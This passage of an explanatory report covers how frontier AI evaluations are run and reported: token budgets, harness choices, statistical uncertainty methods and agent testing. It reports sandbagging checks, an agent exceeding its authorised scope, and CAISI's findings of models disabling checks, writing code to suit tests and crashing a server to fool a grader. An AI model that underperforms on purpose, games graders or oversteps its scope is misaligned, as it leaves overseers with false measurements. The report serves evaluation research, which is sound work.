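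*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two cyber tests. All the models used the same scaffold and prompts. The researchers raised the token limits, replaced old parts of the record with summaries when it grew too long (*compaction*), and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition the models were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts per task under each condition.

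Larger token budgets helped considerably in several fields, but not all. UK AISI's summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

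Telling a model whether its hack has worked is fairly realistic, since a real attacker would find out at once. But nobody can tell a researcher whether a guess at an unsolved problem is right. If a model can submit hundreds of answers to an exam question and stop when one is right, its success shows that it can eventually produce the answer, but not that it knows it. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and on SWE-Bench Pro. Their results without feedback are the better guide to ordinary use of a model for such work.

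Token limits also affect how fast AI appears to improve. UK AISI has a scale like METR's for cyber tasks, but here it uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, rather than half the time. For the best recent models, this length rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI had found that the length doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A low cap affects long tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. No model finished "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

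McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a curve of performance against budget and compare models at equal budgets over a wide range. Readers can then compare two models at any point on their curves and see whether either is still improving at the end. This partly resolves the conflict between comparability and elicitation, but the researchers acknowledge that a shared scaffold may still fail to bring out what some models can do.

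Evaluators don't always need a curve. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) considers the raw score good enough if the evaluator has spent a reasonable amount and spending more barely changes the score. When spending more raises the score a lot, the metric has to take the spending into account. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a model stops reaching harder tasks, and it now runs leading models at several budgets.

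### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A recent result on ARC-AGI-3 is a striking example of how much the protocol can change a score without increasing the cost. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

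The difference came from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the record gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra on both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
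|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also cost less with the Provider Adapter at every effort level. The 99.9% score is the best of six results, so it may be partly due to luck, like the winning prompt in the worked example. That hardly matters here, because ARC Prize published the other five results and they are all above 96%.

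OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

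OpenAI considers these settings the right ones for comparing models because they match how customers use its products, which in CAISI's terms is an appeal to external validity. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it makes scores comparable by giving every developer's model the same minimal interface. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of the score. Someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own software learns more from the 99.9% score. The 62.7% score is safer for ranking models, even though a common harness may put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on stored reasoning. If each developer brings its own harness, the ranking compares combinations of model and software, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in a harness that shows its models at their best.

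The two scores soon caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Those results came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. ARC Prize now states on its leaderboard which harness produced each result.

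### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses to answer scores zero, whatever it knows, so evaluators have to decide whether to test it with its safeguards on or off. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so it refuses certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. A test of dangerous knowledge shows what an ordinary user could get if the safeguards are on, and what someone who bypassed them or stole the model might get if they are off. The International Network asks evaluators to record which they chose and why, and to describe any attempts to bypass the safeguards.

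Developers can go further than most outside evaluators because they can make a *helpful-only* version of a model, one they haven't trained to refuse. Anthropic used one in its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5. In a test of running a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused the tasks. The helpful-only version attempted them but fell well short of being able to run such a campaign on its own. The refusals alone wouldn't have shown whether Opus 5 could do the tasks.

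A helpful-only model might still *sandbag*, meaning deliberately underperform on a test, without openly refusing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check for this. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of several versions of Opus 4.6, including a helpful-only one, and had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that the model had considered either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He doubts that this will remain true, and expects it to fail just when it matters most. The check can catch careless sandbagging, but a clean result doesn't rule out sandbagging by a model that hides its intentions.

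Safeguards can also distinguish one product from another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Two evaluators could test the same model under these two names and get quite different results in those fields.

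### What developers disclose about their settings

Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI and ARC Prize all state the reasoning effort behind at least some of their results. Reasoning effort can change scores substantially. All Things How, a technology website, lists scores for Claude Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam that rise from 43.0% at low effort to 55.4% at the second-highest level, then dip to 54.7% at the highest. Using the highest effort therefore doesn't guarantee that an evaluator has brought out a model's best performance.

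If a report gives one setting incorrectly, readers can end up repeating a test under the wrong conditions. Anthropic has corrected errors of this kind in two of its system cards. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) first gave the limit for one test as 1 million tokens, which Anthropic later corrected to an unlimited budget. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) originally said that Fable had performed best on a test called Vending-Bench at "max effort", which Anthropic changed to "high effort".

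The number of attempts can matter just as much. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that by OpenAI's figures Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 70% of single attempts would reach the same figure. The score over four attempts is the relevant one for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, but a business that must get the right answer first time needs the single-attempt score.

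OpenAI also discloses some changes to its tests. On 22 September, it added a note to its system card for Astra (OpenAI, 2026) saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which examine how the model behaves. An appendix gives Astra's results on the new versions. Without the note, readers could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the model.

UK AISI found that some organisations report the token limits they impose but that the practice is inconsistent. When a model fails under an unstated limit, readers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. A label such as "high effort" or "within four attempts" also leaves out how many other settings the developer tried, and whether it chose among them using the same test items it then reported results on. The International Network asks evaluators to keep a record of the settings they discarded. Developers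 could state in one sentence how many settings they tried and how large a test set they kept out of tuning, which would let readers judge how much of a high score might be luck.

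## How do evaluators calculate and report uncertainty?

Luck affects a score even when an evaluator tries only one set of settings. A model may fail a task on one run and pass it on the next, and different questions on the same subject would give a somewhat different score. CAISI asks evaluators to state this uncertainty (practice 3.1), and NIST AI 800-3 covers how to calculate it.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

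NIST observes that evaluators usually report the share of correct answers without making clear whether they are estimating *benchmark accuracy* or *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score when similar questions are included as well. A company needs benchmark accuracy to check whether an update has made its support agent worse at the same 200 test tickets, and generalized accuracy to estimate how the agent will handle next month's tickets.

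The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but the margins of error differ. Take a benchmark of 200 items with 5 trials each. The model has a 0.9 chance of success on half of the items and a 0.5 chance on the other half, so its average is 70%. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, and the only source of error is the model's inconsistency from run to run. With $n$ items, $K$ trials per item and a success probability of $p_i$ on item $i$, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

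$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.17}{200 \times 5}} \approx 0.013.$$

The 0.17 is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5. Generalized accuracy has a second source of error, because another draw of 200 items might have included more easy ones or more hard ones. The formula therefore gains a term for how much the success probabilities vary between items:

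$$SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{200} + \frac{0.17}{1000}} \approx 0.019.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 67.4% to 72.6% for benchmark accuracy and from 66.2% to 73.8% for generalized accuracy. Other designs with the same mix of items would give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Design | Total runs | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
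|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 trial each | 200 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 200 items, 5 trials each | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 200 items, 50 trials each | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 items, 1 trial each | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

More trials can make the error in benchmark accuracy as small as the evaluator likes, but with only 200 items, the error in generalized accuracy can't fall below 1.4 points. An evaluator who can do 1,000 runs learns more about generalized accuracy by adding 800 new items than by repeating the original 200, though the SWE-bench audits suggest that 800 sound items are hard to find. Repeated trials are still necessary for measuring reliability, the main concern of the Princeton researchers.

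Evaluators don't know the true success probabilities in practice, so they have to estimate the error from the results. For generalized accuracy, they can average the trials for each item, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide it by √200. This captures both sources of error, even with a single trial per item. Estimating the error in benchmark accuracy takes at least two trials per item, because evaluators can't measure how inconsistent the model is from a single result. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is slightly too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy.

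### NIST's mixed model

NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM). It analyses several models' results together and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each question. A simple version is

$$Y_{mik} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{mi}), \qquad \ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \beta_m - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2).$$

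- $Y_{mik}$ is 1 if model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly on trial $k$, and 0 if it doesn't.
- $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly. The logarithm turns it into *log-odds*, which are 0 at a probability of 50% and have no upper or lower limit.
- $\beta_m$ is the capability of model $m$. It is a *fixed effect*, which means that the evaluator estimates it separately for each model.
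- $d_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. It is a *random effect*, which means that the evaluator treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

A model with a capability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 27% for a hard question ($d_i = 2$) and 95% for an easy one ($d_i = -2$). Its generalized accuracy is the average of these chances over the whole bell curve of difficulties. If $\sigma$ is 2, that average is about 65%, lower than 73% because the model loses more on hard questions than it gains on easy ones.

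Even the simple formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions resemble a random draw from some population, which is often doubtful. OpenAI's engineers chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because they seemed clear and fair, so the results generalize at best to other problems that would have passed the same review. The GLMM above also assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, and that a question that is harder for one model is harder for all of them by the same amount in log-odds. A chemistry question that is hard for most models but easy for one would violate the second assumption.

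NIST's researchers tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared GLMMs with two "regression-free" calculations, a simple average over the questions and a version that uses repeated trials. On GPQA-Diamond, all three gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the GLMM the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than they should have been. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an evaluator could conclude that one model had done better on these questions but not that it was better at science.

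The GLMMs also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the difficulty labels the question writers assigned had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results varied more from one table problem to another than from one logic question to another, but they were more consistent across attempts at the same table problem. A wrong answer to a logic question was therefore more likely to become a right one on the next attempt.

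### The standard-error method from Anthropic

NIST's generalized accuracy closely resembles a quantity that Miller had recommended estimating fifteen months earlier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written while he worked at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from an infinite "super-population" of possible questions. Its basic formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. If each item's five trials are averaged first, the formula gives the same 1.9 points in the example above. NIST's main conceptual addition was to distinguish generalized accuracy from accuracy on the fixed benchmark.

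When Miller wrote, developers mostly reported the highest number in bold type with no error bar. He named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a notable exception, though he thought some of its confidence intervals were too narrow and others too wide.

One of Miller's corrections is for questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions on it wrong. Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* explains that several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number about different passages. Miller therefore uses a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for how much scores within a group rise and fall together. On DROP it was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points calculated by treating every question as independent. The score was therefore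 only as precise as one from roughly 1,000 independent questions.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose that a second model scores 65.5% on the 200 items in the example, with the same run-to-run noise and the same pattern of easy and hard items. If an evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the 4.5-point gap is 2.7 points, and the gap could easily be chance. Subtracting the scores item by item removes the error that the models share:

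$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.00037 - \frac{2 \times 0.04}{200}} \approx 0.018.$$

The gap is now about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% level. But the models' separate intervals (66.2% to 73.8% and 61.7% to 69.3%) overlap, so a reader who sees only those might conclude that the models don't differ. The paired comparison requires item-by-item results, which CAISI suggests sharing under practice 3.2.

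Before running a test, evaluators should also check whether it could detect the difference they care about. With the paired standard error of 1.8 points, the example test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points, but would usually miss a gap of 2 points. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) as a shortcut to more precise results. This makes the model more consistent, but it can also change the average score or increase the variation between questions.

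Some of this advice is easy to follow. Miller notes that Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, already calculates the basic standard error correctly, so its users can report it without calculating it themselves.

### UK AISI's hierarchical Bayesian method

UK AISI's researchers considered Miller's advice a good start, but inadequate for expensive tests of agents. His formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over many observations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) points out that one attempt at an agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results. With so few results, the formulas can fail badly. If a model passes 10 tasks out of 10, the estimated standard error is zero, as though the evaluator were certain that the model would never fail. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every success rate as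 equally likely gives an interval from about 72% to nearly 100%.

HiBayES is both a statistical framework and free software. Like NIST's method it uses log-odds, but it adds levels to the model: repeated attempts belong to items, items to subdomains such as Python programming, and subdomains to domains such as coding. For one model tested in several domains, the core of it is

$$\text{Correct}_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\bar{\mu}, \sigma).$$

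Here $n_j$ is the number of items in domain $j$, $p_j$ is the success rate and $\delta_j$ is the same rate in log-odds. The last part pulls each domain's estimate towards the common average $\bar{\mu}$, most strongly where there are few data. This *partial pooling* makes extreme scores from small samples less extreme. Because the method is Bayesian, the evaluator must also specify a *prior*, a distribution describing which values of $\bar{\mu}$ and $\sigma$ are plausible before seeing the results. The output is a probability distribution for each success rate, usually summarised by the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability.

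Such a distribution is useful when a safety rule depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that becomes concerned when a model scores above 25% on a test of a dangerous capability. It would be strange to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as alarming. A model that scores 24% on 200 items, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the evaluator starts with no strong view about the model's true rate, the probability that this rate is above 25% is roughly 37%. The developer can decide in advance how high a probability it will accept.

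The framework's first demonstration used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimated a success rate of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the items tested reasoning. HiBayES sensibly corrects for this by putting overall performance midway between the domains, but averaging the two domain scores would have given much the same figure.

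Luettgau and colleagues also report that the conventional standard errors were much narrower than their own 95% intervals, and warn that this could lead to overconfidence. But a bar of one standard error either side is only about a 68% interval, and most of the difference disappears when both methods use 95% intervals. The conventional 95% interval is about 44% to 50% for the coding result and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost exactly what HiBayES produced.

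The demonstration on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, makes a better case for the method. Each model attempted each task about ten times at a given level of reasoning effort, and on most tasks it either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits such results badly because it predicts many tasks with success rates in between. The researchers switched to a version with a separate success rate for each task, checked that it fitted the data better, and used it to estimate how much extra reasoning helped at each level of difficulty.

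### METR's bootstrapped intervals

METR's main result is a length of time, so the formulas for a percentage don't apply. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR finds such intervals by *bootstrapping*, which uses repeated resampling in place of a formula. For a time horizon, the procedure looks roughly like this:

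1. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Estimate the time horizon again from this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the estimates. The rest span the 95% interval.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average, because the standard formula is just as good, but reasonable for a complicated estimate such as METR's. The resampling has to match the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. Drawing new attempts while keeping the tasks fixed gives an interval for performance on those tasks alone, whereas drawing new tasks also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, tested several bootstrap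 methods on simulated data and found that some went wrong because they described a different quantity from the intended one.

The upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview is 6.5 times the lower end, or about 2.7 doublings. The interval is also lopsided, extending 7.5 hours below the estimate and 39 hours above it. Resampling can't make up for a shortage of very long tasks, so the upper limit depends heavily on the shape of the curve METR fits to the shorter ones. The wording "at least 16 hours" is a helpful warning not to treat the middle of the interval as a precise measurement.

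### Whether mixed models are worth the effort

For a large benchmark, a mixed model may add little to Miller's one-line formula. The HiBayES study compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Conventional tests found significant differences on two of four benchmarks, and the Bayesian model indicated much the same differences. Luettgau and colleagues argue that the Bayesian intervals also show the size of each difference, but so does the confidence interval that Miller recommends for the paired difference.

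The extra assumptions can also do harm, especially with small samples. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstration, the prior for $\sigma$ favoured values of around 0.1 or less, which correspond to differences of only a few percentage points between domains. The actual difference was 37 points, and it took thousands of answers to outweigh the prior. With 20 items per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together, and the evaluator might have reported that the model was mediocre at both reasoning and coding when it was strong at the first and weak at the second. The researchers do recommend simulating from the prior before the analysis to check whether it implies anything implausible. Their rule for declaring two models equivalent, which requires one interval to lie entirely inside the other, is also risky with few data. For example, it would count models with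 intervals of 40% to 80% and 58% to 62% as equivalent, mainly because the evaluator knows so little about the first model.

NIST replies that simpler methods make assumptions too, often without evaluators noticing, and that a GLMM provides some ways to check its own. A GLMM that fits the data also gives narrower intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, shows how large the effect can be. Averaging the judgements for each paper gave a barely significant difference in factual correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 (p = .046), while a mixed model of the individual review comments gave p < .001. Some of this gain may come from the model's assumptions, because it allowed some papers to be easier to review than others but assumed the same gap between reviewers on every paper.

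The difficulty estimates may be more useful than the narrower intervals. If nearly every model fails a question, including models that do well on similar questions, the question may have a wrong answer key or a faulty check. OpenAI found about 82 problems with such errors in SWE-bench Verified by having people examine the problems a strong model kept failing. With a list of suspiciously difficult items, they would have known where to start.

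Software has reduced the programming involved. Besides the HiBayES package, tidyverse, a collection of free tools for the statistical language R, has a tutorial on analysing repeated runs of several AI models. Checking that the statistical model fits still takes skill, and Luettgau and colleagues themselves rate the difficulty of quality control as high. For one AI model on a benchmark of several hundred independent questions, the simple formula is good enough. The case for a mixed model is stronger when there are many AI models, uneven numbers of attempts or very few expensive tasks. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, mentions lower costs as a benefit, since an evaluator may need fewer runs.

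### What developers publish

Developers rarely use any of these methods in full. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that benchmark results seldom came with a measure of uncertainty, and that most of the measures given relied on the central limit theorem. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, describes more recent practice in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. He noticed more error bars than before, but nearly all showed one standard error either side of the score, and many had no clear label. Readers tend to take such a bar as the range of plausible values, although a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. METR was the only organisation he came across that plotted labelled 95% intervals.

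Arawjo mentions that Google DeepMind gave accuracy "±" a standard error for a system that does mathematics. Anthropic labelled recent benchmark results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without specifying whether a bar is a standard error or a confidence interval. The phrase "within problems" suggests that Anthropic resampled attempts and kept the problems fixed, so the bars would show uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. For the 70% score in the worked example, an unlabelled bar could extend 1.3, 1.9, 2.6 or 3.8 points either side, depending on which kind of accuracy the evaluator was estimating and whether the bar showed one standard error or a 95% interval.

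OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra varies from test to test. The table below lists what OpenAI states in the passage introducing each of five results, four from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and one from the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Result | Uncertainty | Number of cases | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) | 95% confidence intervals | Not given | Not given |
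| Lower score than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful image requests | "Not statistically significant" | Not given | Not given |
| 99.79% resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol | Not given | More than 54,000 tasks | Not given |
| Exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases, against 48% for Sol | Not given | Not given | Not given |

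The 0% figure is hard to interpret without the number of cases. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent attempts, the upper limit of a 95% interval for its true rate is about $3/n$. Zero in 100 attempts is compatible with a rate of 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%. The improvement over Sol's 48% would be obvious in either case, but the difference between 3% and 0.3% would matter a great deal to a company that planned to run Astra a million times.

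Although the comparison of flags covers many tasks, its precision depends mostly on the number of flags. If Sol had received 100 flags and Astra 50, the 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's would run from about 0.36 to 0.70. With ten times as many flags, it would run from about 0.45 to 0.56. The second decimal place of the 99.79% figure would be uncertain even with 10,000 attempts, since the interval would extend about 0.09 percentage points either side.

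OpenAI states the confidence level for its jailbreak test results, which makes them clearer than Anthropic's bootstrapped error bars. For the other results, reporting the number of cases would let readers calculate an approximate confidence interval, provided the cases were independent.

### Errors that no interval covers

All of these intervals measure the effect of chance on a particular test. They don't allow for mistakes in the test itself, and collecting more data can make a misleading result look more certain. If the model in the first section had repaired 60% of 50,000 small faulty programs instead of 60% of 50, the 95% interval would shrink to less than half a percentage point either side. The evaluator would still not know whether the model could maintain a real accounting system, because the benchmark measures a different construct.

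A weak scaffold causes a similar problem. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, an agent benchmark measures the combination of model and scaffold, so an estimate of the model's ability partly reflects the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the harness and the reasoning effort, and no interval calculated from runs on one harness would have predicted the result on the other. An evaluator can estimate this kind of variation only by testing several scaffolds. *AI Cartography* (2026) does something comparable with public leaderboards, dividing the variation in scores among the model's architecture, the benchmark, who submitted the result, and deployment and tuning choices.

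Contamination biases scores upward, so averaging over more items doesn't remove it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's figures, reports that the model's score on one cybersecurity benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, the standard error would not have indicated that such a large drop was possible, because the usual formula gives zero for a score of 100%.

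Intervals don't account for mistakes in running a test either. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results because it had configured the test wrongly. Intervals also don't account for decisions about what counts as a success, which is why METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

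## How do evaluators test agents and deal with cheating?

Evaluators have a harder time deciding what counts as a success when the model can act. Software can check a chatbot's answer to a chemistry question against a key. An agent repairing a program may issue hundreds of commands, but the scoring software usually checks only the end state, such as whether the program now passes its tests, so an agent that copied the repair from the internet gets the same score as one that worked it out.

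The International Network left agents out of its guide because they raise extra problems with reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the *sandbox* (the closed environment where an agent works). For more detail, it refers readers to sources including CAISI's draft, which covers agents, and METR's example protocol.

### Settings that matter for agents

A test described by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, shows how much an evaluator has to decide. It used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges from hacking competitions. In each one the agent breaks into a system or examines some files to find a secret string, the flag. The researchers made these choices:

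- Tools: the agent could run Python code and type commands into a computer with the Kali Linux operating system.
- Length: each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, with no limit on time or on the number of actions.
- Scoring: an attempt passed if the agent submitted the right flag, and it could submit as many as it liked.
- Repetition: there were ten attempts at each challenge, or 400 in all.
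- Context: the researchers told the agent that it was solving cybersecurity tasks, but not that they were evaluating it.

Any of these choices could change the score. For instance, unlimited submissions let an agent guess. CAISI looked for guessing in its own Cybench tests and found that all 14 models in its analysis had tried it on at least one challenge. None succeeded, because flags are hard to guess, but on a multiple-choice test an agent with unlimited submissions could try every option until it got the right one.

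### Cheating in CAISI's own tests

In December 2025, two months before the draft guidance, CAISI published Hamin and Edelman's review of its old transcripts. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that gives away the answer, while in *grader gaming* it satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended task.

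By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a rule or meaning to deceive anyone. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for the validity of a measurement. Whether a model would knowingly disobey a user is an important but separate question.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models search them for cheating, as its paper *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes. Three reviewer models each received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each reviewer reported any cheating it found, with the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every case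 in which cheating had apparently led to a success.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
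| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed a server without using the intended weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CAISI describes these rates as lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. The rates are also averages over several models. All the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks that way, so its score was up to 1 percentage point too high.

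The problem was more serious on CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit a known software vulnerability. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an infinite loop. It sent the server an endless stream of random data instead, and the server stopped responding. The scoring software checked only whether the server was down, so GPT-4o passed. Several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. If a model had a reported success rate of 20% and cheated at the average rate, about a quarter of its successes would be false.

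### CAISI's three recommendations

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* first advises evaluators to review transcripts with the help of AI tools. CAISI began with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged too much, because people can discard false alarms but won't see cases the AI misses. Telling the AI reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable. CAISI also suggests sharing transcripts, or at least the review method.

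Human checks matter because cheating is rare. Suppose agents succeed by cheating in 30 of 10,000 transcripts. An automated reviewer that catches all 30 and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags will be correct.

CAISI also recommends closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly. It now runs coding tests entirely offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved websites, because human hackers consult documentation too. Internet access can raise scores considerably. CAISI cites a Scale AI finding that models did about 15% worse once they could no longer reach Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

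CAISI's own instructions had sometimes been too loose and sometimes too strict. In CVE-Bench, it had not told agents to use the specified vulnerability, so GPT-4o broke no rule when it flooded the server. It had also forbidden agents to look up any further information about the vulnerability, even though it considered downloading and studying the target's source code reasonable. In its new instructions, CAISI allows agents to study the source code, bans ready-made exploits, and warns that crashing the server without using the specified vulnerability counts as a failure. Evaluators also have to enforce such rules, or a model that breaks them will outscore one that follows them.

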